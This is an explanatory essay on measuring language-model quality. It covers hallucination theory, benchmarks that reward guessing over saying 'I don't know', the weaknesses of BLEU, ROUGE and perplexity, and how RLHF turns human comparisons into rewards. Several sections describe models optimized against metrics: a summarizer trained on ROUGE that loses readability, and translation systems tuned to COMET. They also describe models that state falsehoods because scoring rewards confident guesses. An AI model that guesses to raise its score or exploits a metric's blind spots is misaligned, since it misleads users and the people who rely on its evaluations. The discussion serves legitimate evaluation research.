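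The multiple-choice version has since lost much of its value. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent without seeing the questions. The true answers have a recognisable style. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25 percent of them open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, introduced a replacement that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form and length. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human performance. By then the original questions had been public for more than three years, so newer models may have trained on them.

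### Facts that the training text cannot settle

A model asked for an obscure birthday may have no date to copy, right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

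Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved that good prediction produces errors of this kind even when the training text contains none. They considered arbitrary facts that a model could not work out from any rule, such as who ate what for lunch and where. Their theorem applies to calibrated models. When a calibrated model generates pieces of information with a given probability, those pieces appear in real text with the same frequency, on average.

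The proof starts from Alan Turing's estimate of how much new text will state facts absent from the training data. The estimate is the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If you remove one randomly chosen statement of a fact from the data, that fact is absent from the rest only if it occurred once.

Suppose that half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions. About half of future posts will then describe meals missing from the training data. A model that only repeated its training posts would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would give those posts a total probability of 1 when they account for only half of new text. About half of a calibrated model's output must describe unseen lunches. The model cannot distinguish the real ones from the far more numerous imaginary ones, so nearly half of what it writes about lunch is false.

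For any training algorithm, with at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data,

H ≥ M − C − 300·(T/F) − 7/√n

H is the rate of hallucination, M is the share of training facts that occur once, and C measures miscalibration. T is the number of true facts, F is the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. This version assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, concludes that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the share of unseen facts exceeds a small error term, and that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that share.

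The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It does not explain errors about facts that recur in the training text or follow a rule, as in arithmetic. Most published articles, for example, appear in many reference lists and indexes, so the citations that early chatbots invented must have another cause, perhaps limited capacity. The theorem also does not cover models that later training has made less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

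Kalai and colleagues extended the result to other errors, to prompted models and to the answer "I don't know". They did so by comparing writing with a seemingly easier task, labelling statements as valid or false. Half of the statements to label come from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this if it labels a statement valid whenever it would write that statement with a probability above 1/F. The two tasks are then linked by

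error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − T/F − δ

where T now counts all valid statements, including "I don't know", and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the model labels 20 percent of the falsehoods as valid and rejects true statements that account for 40 percent of real text. It writes each of the accepted falsehoods with a probability above 1/F, so together they make up more than 20 percent of its output. If the model is calibrated, about 40 percent of its output must also fall below the threshold. True statements can make up very little of that 40 percent, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/F. Nearly all of it is therefore false, and the total error rate is about 60 percent. This is twice the misclassification rate, which is the average of 20 and 40 percent, or 30 percent.

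For birthdays that never appeared in training, no method of labelling dates as right or wrong can beat chance, so the misclassification rate is near one half. A calibrated model that names a date is then almost always wrong. Spelling mistakes, by contrast, are easy to label, and models rarely misspell words. Sometimes errors come from the model's own limitations. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

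Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. Systems that never hallucinate are still possible. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Developers can also train a base model further so that it gives that reply more often.

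### Statements that a supplied document does not support

When a model is given the relevant text, a system can check the model's draft against that text and discard anything that does not match. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why a model must add claims that are not in a source document.

Models still add information that is missing from the text they are given. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT did this in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Vectara, a search company, runs a test in which models summarise documents. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a vendor's compilation, gives rates on that test for two 2026 models, 9.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These models can answer much harder questions than whether a sentence appears in a document, so the remaining errors seem to come more from a failure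 to check than from a lack of ability.

### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

A base model guesses because it imitates text in which people mostly state facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after fine-tuning because developers try to do well on tests that reward it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing scores at least as well as abstaining at any level of confidence.

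Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when it doesn't know scores 60. The model that always guesses scores 64 and states 36 falsehoods on average, so it ranks first on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

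Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake. An answer that has a probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer held at 60 percent confidence is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and the model does better to abstain.

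| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points and the guesser drops to −44.

Some older exams, including the American SAT, also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because a model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty it has not been given. They also want it in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test kept rewarding guesses.

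This argument about incentives has no training experiment behind it, so it proves that guessing raises scores but not that the scores made models guess. Instruction tuning on demonstrations that always contain an answer could also teach models to guess. An experiment could compare two copies of a model, one trained with a penalty for errors and one without.

### Guessing and abstention in 2025 and 2026

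One benchmark does penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built from 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model is told to answer only if it is confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer counts as 0. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

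Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share to which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an abstention. A rate of 80 percent therefore does not mean that 80 percent of all the model's answers were false.

Of the 36 models tested in late 2025, only three scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but rarely declined to answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, despite slightly lower accuracy. The table adds two later models from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

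| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈49% | ≈31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ≈22% | ≈−6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | ≈40% | ≈14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | ≈33% | ≈10 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview beats Claude Opus 4.5 here despite guessing far more, because it also answers more questions correctly. But if each mistake lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would give Gemini about −67 and Claude about −56. The ranking depends on how bad we consider a false answer compared with a missing one.

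Newer models answer many more questions correctly. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67. That implies wrong answers on about 12 percent of all questions, or roughly 57 percent of those it did not get right. The second figure was about 49 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus. The two question sets differ, but there is little sign that Anthropic's best model has become more likely to abstain. It makes fewer false statements mostly because it can answer more of the questions correctly.

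Google's models changed in the other direction. Two versions of Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of 4 percent on the revised set, compared with 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the original one. New questions are unlikely to explain a drop that large, so a developer can evidently get a model to stop guessing. But a low rate alone does not make a model useful. In earlier results on the original questions from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44.

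*KGHaluBench* (2026) also found this trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions for 38.8 percent of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Llama declined to answer more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* considers too many to be useful.

Developers' own reports show that models differ in how often they abstain when unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model said it was unsure on 55.2 percent of these questions and was wrong on 12.1 percent. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions without access to sources. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and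 its net score was slightly lower.

Error rates are much lower in ordinary use than on tests made of hard questions. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reported that 5.8 percent of responses had at least one major error, down from 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access checked the responses for errors. Only 0.8 percent of individual claims were wrong, but a response usually contains several claims.

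### Better scoring or human feedback

For a short question with a known answer, better scoring is enough to discourage guessing. In the example, the guesser and the cautious model swap ranks when the penalty for wrong answers changes, even though their answers stay the same. A program can compute either score, so developers can train models on it without human raters, as they can in mathematics.

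People still have to decide how heavily to penalise a mistake. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong pub-quiz answer. They consider this impractical for a general benchmark and would accept even an arbitrary threshold, as long as the instructions state it. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. People had to judge what a law firm could use to set that rule, but they had to do so only once.

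People also have to check that the automatic grader is right. Jackson and colleagues had a program write the questions from authoritative sources, had people review them, and chose the grading model that agreed best with human graders. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a version of GPT-3 to grade answers to their own questions, using about 15,500 answers that people had labelled and 6,900 reference answers. It matched human verdicts on 90 to 96 percent of answers from models left out of its training. This saved later researchers from reading every answer, though the grader had learned what counts as true from human feedback.

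Long answers are harder to score. A biography may contain fifty correct statements and one false one, and the formula with t doesn't account for a vague date or a sensible omission. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out such cases. Human raters can weigh them, but they also overlook factual errors. A rater who always prefers a confident answer to an honest "I don't know" would reward guessing just as the benchmarks do.

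## Why automatic metrics misjudge the quality of text

A toxicity classifier checks for one kind of fault, and a short factual question has a known answer. Translations, summaries and explanations are harder to score, because two good ones may have few words in common. Researchers have still relied on automatic metrics to score them. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016), a thesis on translation software, gives the usual reasons: metrics are cheap, they quickly show which changes help, and they avoid the subjective errors of human judges. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that up to 60 percent of research on natural language generation (NLG) from 2012 to 2015 relied on automatic metrics.

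### Counting shared words

BLEU, which appeared in 2002 for translation, and ROUGE, which followed in 2004 for summaries, score an output by the words it shares with a reference text. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. If m is the number of matches,

P = m / (words in the output)

R = m / (words in the reference)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P penalises extra words, and recall R penalises missing ones. A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in both texts, so seven uses of "the" count as two matches if the reference contains it twice. ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words.

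Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take the drug", and a system writes "the patient should take the drug". This reverses the meaning, but all six words occur in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and the F-score is 0.92. "He must avoid this medicine" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

BLEU uses precision alone, for runs of one to four words:

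BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. B is a brevity penalty, included because a very short output can easily have perfect precision. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, B is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

| Output | Meaning | ROUGE-1 F | ROUGE-2 F | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the drug | Reversed | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0 |
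| the patient must not take the drug | Correct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| he must avoid this medicine | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions of ROUGE give the dangerous instruction the highest score. BLEU scores the close paraphrase highest, but only because removing "not" breaks every four-word run, and it gives the dangerous instruction and the free paraphrase the same score of zero. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, so a zero on one sentence matters little. The underlying problem is that "not" counts as only one word among seven, so leaving out the first "the" instead would also give a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92.

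### One reference for many good answers

Even a few choices of wording allow many versions of the sentence about the drug. Three ways to name the patient, three ways to say "should not", three verbs and three words for the drug give 81 versions, and the reference is one of them. BLEU can compare a sentence with several references, but Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) point out in *Tangled up in BLEU* that researchers had for years supplied only one.

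More references would help with translation, where the source text fixes the content. They would help much less with tasks such as giving career advice, where good answers differ in content as well as wording. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that comparison with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. ROUGE, for instance, works less well on summaries that rephrase an article than on those that copy sentences from it.

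References can also be flawed. Gehrmann and colleagues describe datasets for turning tables into text in which the human-written references contain facts missing from the table. A system that invents similar facts scores higher for doing so.

A translation system can also produce better translations than the references used to score it. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate the output of competing translation systems and tests how well automatic metrics agree with those ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters placed the professional reference translations from English into Russian between ninth and eleventh out of 19 entries. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference can give a better translation a lower score because of its improvements.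 BLEU, one such metric, agreed with human ratings considerably less in the language pairs where raters ranked the reference low than in those where they ranked it first.

### Perplexity

Perplexity involves no comparison between an output and a reference, so it fails for another reason. It restates the likelihood loss L from pretraining as an average per token. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = e^(L/N)

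Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote and the model has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The calculation does not assess what the model itself would write. Models A and B in the freezing-water example therefore both have a perplexity of 2.5 on "Celsius", although B usually completes the sentence wrongly. Perplexity also stays the same when developers change how they sample from a model's probabilities, even if the change makes the model repeat itself.

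A researcher could instead treat the probability of an output as a measure of its quality. A team from the University of Amsterdam entered such a metric in the 2025 WMT task. It scored each translation by the average likelihood of its tokens under a specially trained version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, without using human ratings. The task measured how often each metric agreed with raters about which of two translation systems was better, with more weight on clear differences. Guessing gives about 0.5. The likelihood metric scored 0.466, below the 0.509 of a control metric that used the source text but not the translation.

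### Agreement with human raters

Researchers check how well metrics match people's opinions by having both score the same outputs and calculating a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Novikova and colleagues tested 21 metrics on 2,460 short descriptions of hotels and restaurants, which three systems had written from structured data. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality.

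No metric correlated even moderately with human ratings of single outputs. Among metrics based on shared words, the highest correlation was 0.30, between BLEU-1 and ratings of one system's informativeness on one dataset. The number of words in the output had a correlation of 0.33 with the same ratings. When the metrics were used to predict whether raters would prefer one of two outputs or rate them equally, the predictions were right 31 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 45 percent for random scores.

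The raters did not agree perfectly with each other, which lowers the correlation that any metric can reach. Their reliability was 0.45, where 1 is complete agreement. Even on a pessimistic reading of that figure, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about √0.45, or 0.67, so noise in the ratings does not explain correlations of 0.3 and below.

The metrics matched human ratings more closely for bad text. For outputs that raters had found uninformative, correlations between word-based metrics and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, but for average and good outputs they barely reached 0.2. Low ratings made up at most 7 percent of the total. Such metrics become less useful as systems improve, because fewer outputs are bad enough for the metrics to detect.

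Automatic metrics have also done poorly at judging summaries. In one study that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, five raters judged each of 100 machine-written summaries of news articles for relevance, faithfulness to the article and two kinds of linguistic quality. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with any of the four ratings. In another study, on notes of medical consultations, counting the edits needed to turn the output into the reference worked better than ROUGE.

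### Why averages look better

Novikova and colleagues found more agreement between automatic metrics and human ratings when they compared whole systems. On all three datasets, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness. Those are only three comparisons, but there is a statistical reason to expect the pattern.

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, and one system is better than another by half a standard deviation. If you take one output from each, the metric will score the better system's output higher only about 53 percent of the time. If you average the scores of 1,000 outputs from each, the better system will have the higher average about 99 percent of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out.

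Averaging over more outputs cancels only random errors, though. If a metric consistently scores one type of system too low, more outputs make the wrong ranking look more certain. BLEU's correlation with human judgement was low in most of the WMT evaluations from 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this may have been because strong systems based on hand-written rules tended to get low BLEU scores.

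High correlations across systems can also be misleading. Mathur and colleagues showed this with the WMT results of 2019, where metrics that used references generally had correlations above 0.8. For example, if people score four systems 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a metric gives them 32, 34, 31 and 33, the correlation is zero. Adding a terrible system that people score 40 and the metric scores 10 raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric still can't rank the four systems worth using.

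Mathur and colleagues identified such outliers by how far their human scores lay from the median, and recalculated the correlations without them. For translation from English into German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing outliers sometimes raised the correlation instead. For translation from Gujarati into English, removing a poor system that most metrics had overrated raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

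Mathur and colleagues found no consistent tendency for metrics to do worst among the strongest systems, although earlier WMT results had suggested one. Correlations calculated from only four systems at a time were too unstable to establish a trend. From German into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. A likelier explanation for low correlations among the top systems is that some were so close in quality that even the human ranking was partly chance. Mathur and colleagues conclude that metrics are an inadequate substitute for human evaluation in translation research.

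### Why weak metrics stayed in use

BLEU was still the standard metric in 2020, even though other metrics had outperformed it in every edition of the WMT metrics task. Gehrmann and colleagues blame incentives, because researchers get published by presenting new models, while careful evaluation takes work that mostly reveals a model's weaknesses. They checked 66 recent papers against 29 recommendations for better evaluation and found that the papers followed an average of 27 percent of them.

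Developing better metrics also takes a large collection of model outputs and human judgements of them, which researchers seldom publish. Gehrmann and colleagues call this a circular dependency because evaluation can improve only once the people who build models start evaluating them better.

They also distinguish between choosing the best of several models and finding out how good a model is. An average score may be enough to choose a model, but it will not reveal that a summarizer invents a name in one article out of fifty.

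Researchers often read too much into small differences in scores, even when they are only choosing between models. According to Lavie and colleagues, translation researchers generally regard a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as meaningful. In the 2025 results, a difference in BLEU had to reach 0.87 points for 80 percent confidence that it was not a fluke of the test sentences, and 3.0 points for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference.

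### Training on a metric

When a metric is used only for measurement, it scores outputs that a system would have produced anyway. Training on the metric, or using it to pick outputs, favours whatever scores highly, including outputs that the metric overrates. Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and that both vary equally around zero. A system writes 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but only half of the gain is quality. The other half is error, so the metric badly overrates the chosen candidate even though its errors average out across all candidates.

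Quality still improves in that example, but it can fall if a system can raise its score by worsening something the metric ignores. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) demonstrated this in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a news summarizer in three ways: to predict human summaries, to raise its ROUGE score through reinforcement learning, and to do both at once. Five people then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

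| Training objective | ROUGE-1 (× 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries, many of which ended in short, truncated sentences. ROUGE was still useful as a training signal, since the model trained on both ROUGE and likelihood had the best human ratings. Likelihood training presumably kept its sentences close to those that people write, so ROUGE could influence the content without making the summaries hard to read. Stiennon and colleagues later compared optimizing ROUGE with optimizing a model of human preferences.

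Better metrics have blind spots too. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for those of COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Their method has a translation model write many candidates for a sentence, then treats the candidates as references for one another. It picks the candidate y with the highest average score,

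ŷ = argmax over y of (1/n) · Σᵢ u(y, yᵢ)

where u is the metric and y₁, …, yₙ are the sampled translations. No training takes place, but the choice still favours whatever the metric overrates. With COMET as the metric, the chosen translations contained too many wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich confirmed that COMET was not sensitive enough to such errors, and found that training it further on artificial examples of them did not fully solve the problem. Most ordinary translations get the numbers right, so a correlation study could easily have missed this.

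The same effect now distorts the competition that tests the metrics. Some entrants in the 2025 WMT translation task had tuned their systems to metrics, for example by using one as a reward. Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET's agreement with human raters about which system was better rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77. COMET is a popular target for tuning and BLEU no longer is, so tuning is the most likely cause of COMET's lower agreement in the full set. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns entrants that its automatic ranking may favour systems that used metrics to select their translations. A ranking based on human evaluation later replaced it.

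### Metrics that learn from raters

Researchers responded to the weaknesses of word counting by training metrics on people's judgements. Google's BLEURT reads an output and a reference, and COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, also reads the source text. Both start from a network that has already learned about language from large amounts of text. Developers then train the network to predict the scores that human raters gave, typically by reducing

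Σ (s(x, y, r) − h)²

where s is the metric's score for output y, given source x and reference r, and h is the human score. Such a metric can learn that "must avoid" means much the same as "should not take", and that dropping a "not" is serious.

Quality estimation metrics work without a reference translation. COMETKiwi, for instance, uses only the source text and the translation being scored, so a company can apply it to texts that nobody has translated before.

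These metrics can score new outputs without a person reading each one, but they are trained on human ratings. The 2022 version of COMET learned from ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019 and from another rated collection. Google's MetricX-25 used WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Unlike the labels behind most toxicity classifiers, these ratings are human feedback in the strict sense.

The ratings used to train a learned metric also limit what it can detect. According to Lavie and colleagues, trained metrics do worse on subject matter absent from their training data, and tend to give low scores to any translation into a language whose translations were usually poor in that data. The 2025 systems also made unfamiliar mistakes, such as writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could pick out catastrophic translations,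 which a rater had scored below 10 out of 100, by combining precision and recall as ROUGE does. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86 percent and Claude 4 73 percent, compared with 42 percent for COMET and 18 percent for BLEU.

### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

Simple metrics did unexpectedly well in the 2025 task. The three best at judging individual translations were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare words by their meaning in context, and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. None of the three was trained on human ratings. General-purpose language models prompted to act as judges were best at ranking whole systems but poor on individual translations.

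Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this. The texts were paragraph-length and harder than in earlier years, and the task covered more languages. Longer texts may have helped the overlap metrics, since differences in wording are more likely to average out over a paragraph.

The 2026 results look different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces the official figures for eight language pairs. The measures for individual translations differed between the two years, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

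| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Single translations, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single translations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi (2022 version) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

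By 2026, the best prompted models were clearly ahead both at ranking systems and at scoring single translations, without any reference. But the choice of model matters. One judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two 2026 measures, below chrF's 0.746. Although chrF only counts matching character sequences, it still ranks systems well, trailing Gemini by 0.034. It trails by 0.135 on single translations, which a training signal has to score correctly.

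The strongest argument that metrics have caught up with people comes from comparing them with individual annotators. At Tencent, ten professional annotators who had studied English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to produce a standard. Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, has language models list a translation's errors before scoring it. It matched the standard on which of two translations of the same text was better in 59.9 percent of cases. The annotators averaged 54.7 percent, and only three of the ten beat TransRubric. If anything, the comparison favoured the annotators, because the standard was based on their own scores.

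TransRubric was also more consistent. The scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across the ten annotators, but only 3.3 points across ten runs of the metric. However, this compares ten different people with one system run ten times, and the system could make the same mistake in every run. Also, 54.7 percent is close to chance, so most of these translations were probably hard to tell apart. Still, a developer who planned to hire one such annotator to choose between similar translations would probably have done better with the metric.

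Those choices could still be judged right only by comparison with the experts' revised average. WMT (2026) likewise uses human ratings as its gold standard, even though its reference translations may now be machine translations that people have corrected, or entirely synthetic. In July 2026 it dropped English-to-Korean translation from the metrics task because the organisers could not get people to rate it.

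## How human comparisons are turned into a training signal

Developers train assistants using reward models, which are similar to learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT. Both predict people's judgements of an output, but a reward model usually learns from preference comparisons and is used mainly in training. Developers adjust a language model to raise the reward model's score, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This lets a limited number of human comparisons guide training on many more outputs. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, then trained each summarizer on a million of its own summaries.

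### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually start with a model that they have already fine-tuned on good examples. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a recent tutorial, present much the same steps that Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020:

1. Models write two outputs for the same input.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict such choices.
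4. They train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Raters never supply that number, so developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

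Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is σ(1), or 73 percent. The loss on each comparison is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

which is 0.31 if the rater did pick A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Reducing the average loss widens the gap between two scores when their order matches the rater's choice, and narrows or reverses it when it doesn't.

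Only the differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each output's value with random noise and picks whichever seems better, so it allows for raters who contradict one another. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. But the same gap could come from 100 people who all find A slightly better and sometimes pick B by mistake, or from two groups with firm, opposite views. A single score per output also can't represent circular preferences, where people choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

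### Training against the score

During reinforcement learning, the language model generates an output, the reward model scores the whole output, and an algorithm makes outputs with better-than-expected scores more likely. In principle, this addresses all three problems that Stiennon and colleagues identified in likelihood training. An invented fact can lower the score more than an odd synonym does, provided that raters treated them differently. Training no longer pushes the language model to assign probability to bad text just because people wrote it. The model also learns from its own outputs, including its mistakes, instead of only from human text.

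Training on the score alone could lead the language model towards outputs unlike any that raters had compared. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the post and y is the summary. The probability of the summary is π(y|x) under the model being trained and π₀(y|x) under the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. At the paper's value of 0.05, a summary that training has made 1,000 times more likely loses 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35 points.

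The average of that logarithm over the model's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It was 14 nats for the final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. In a 40-token summary, each token was therefore about 1.4 times more likely on average than before.

The KL penalty also discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares the penalty to an adjustment cost in economics. Most RLHF systems still use it in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

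For a given reward model, the language model with the highest average penalised reward has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10 percent of the time and a poor one otherwise, and the good answer scores 1 point higher. The best model then gives the good answer 45 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9 percent with β at 0.1.

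Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula in reverse. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward must equal β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the shared term cancels. The loss then depends only on the probabilities the language model gives the two answers before and after training, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

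### Human feedback against ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries because the field already had a standard metric, ROUGE. They used Reddit posts, mostly about relationships, whose writers had added short summaries. These summaries served as reference texts, and the supervised models learned to predict them.

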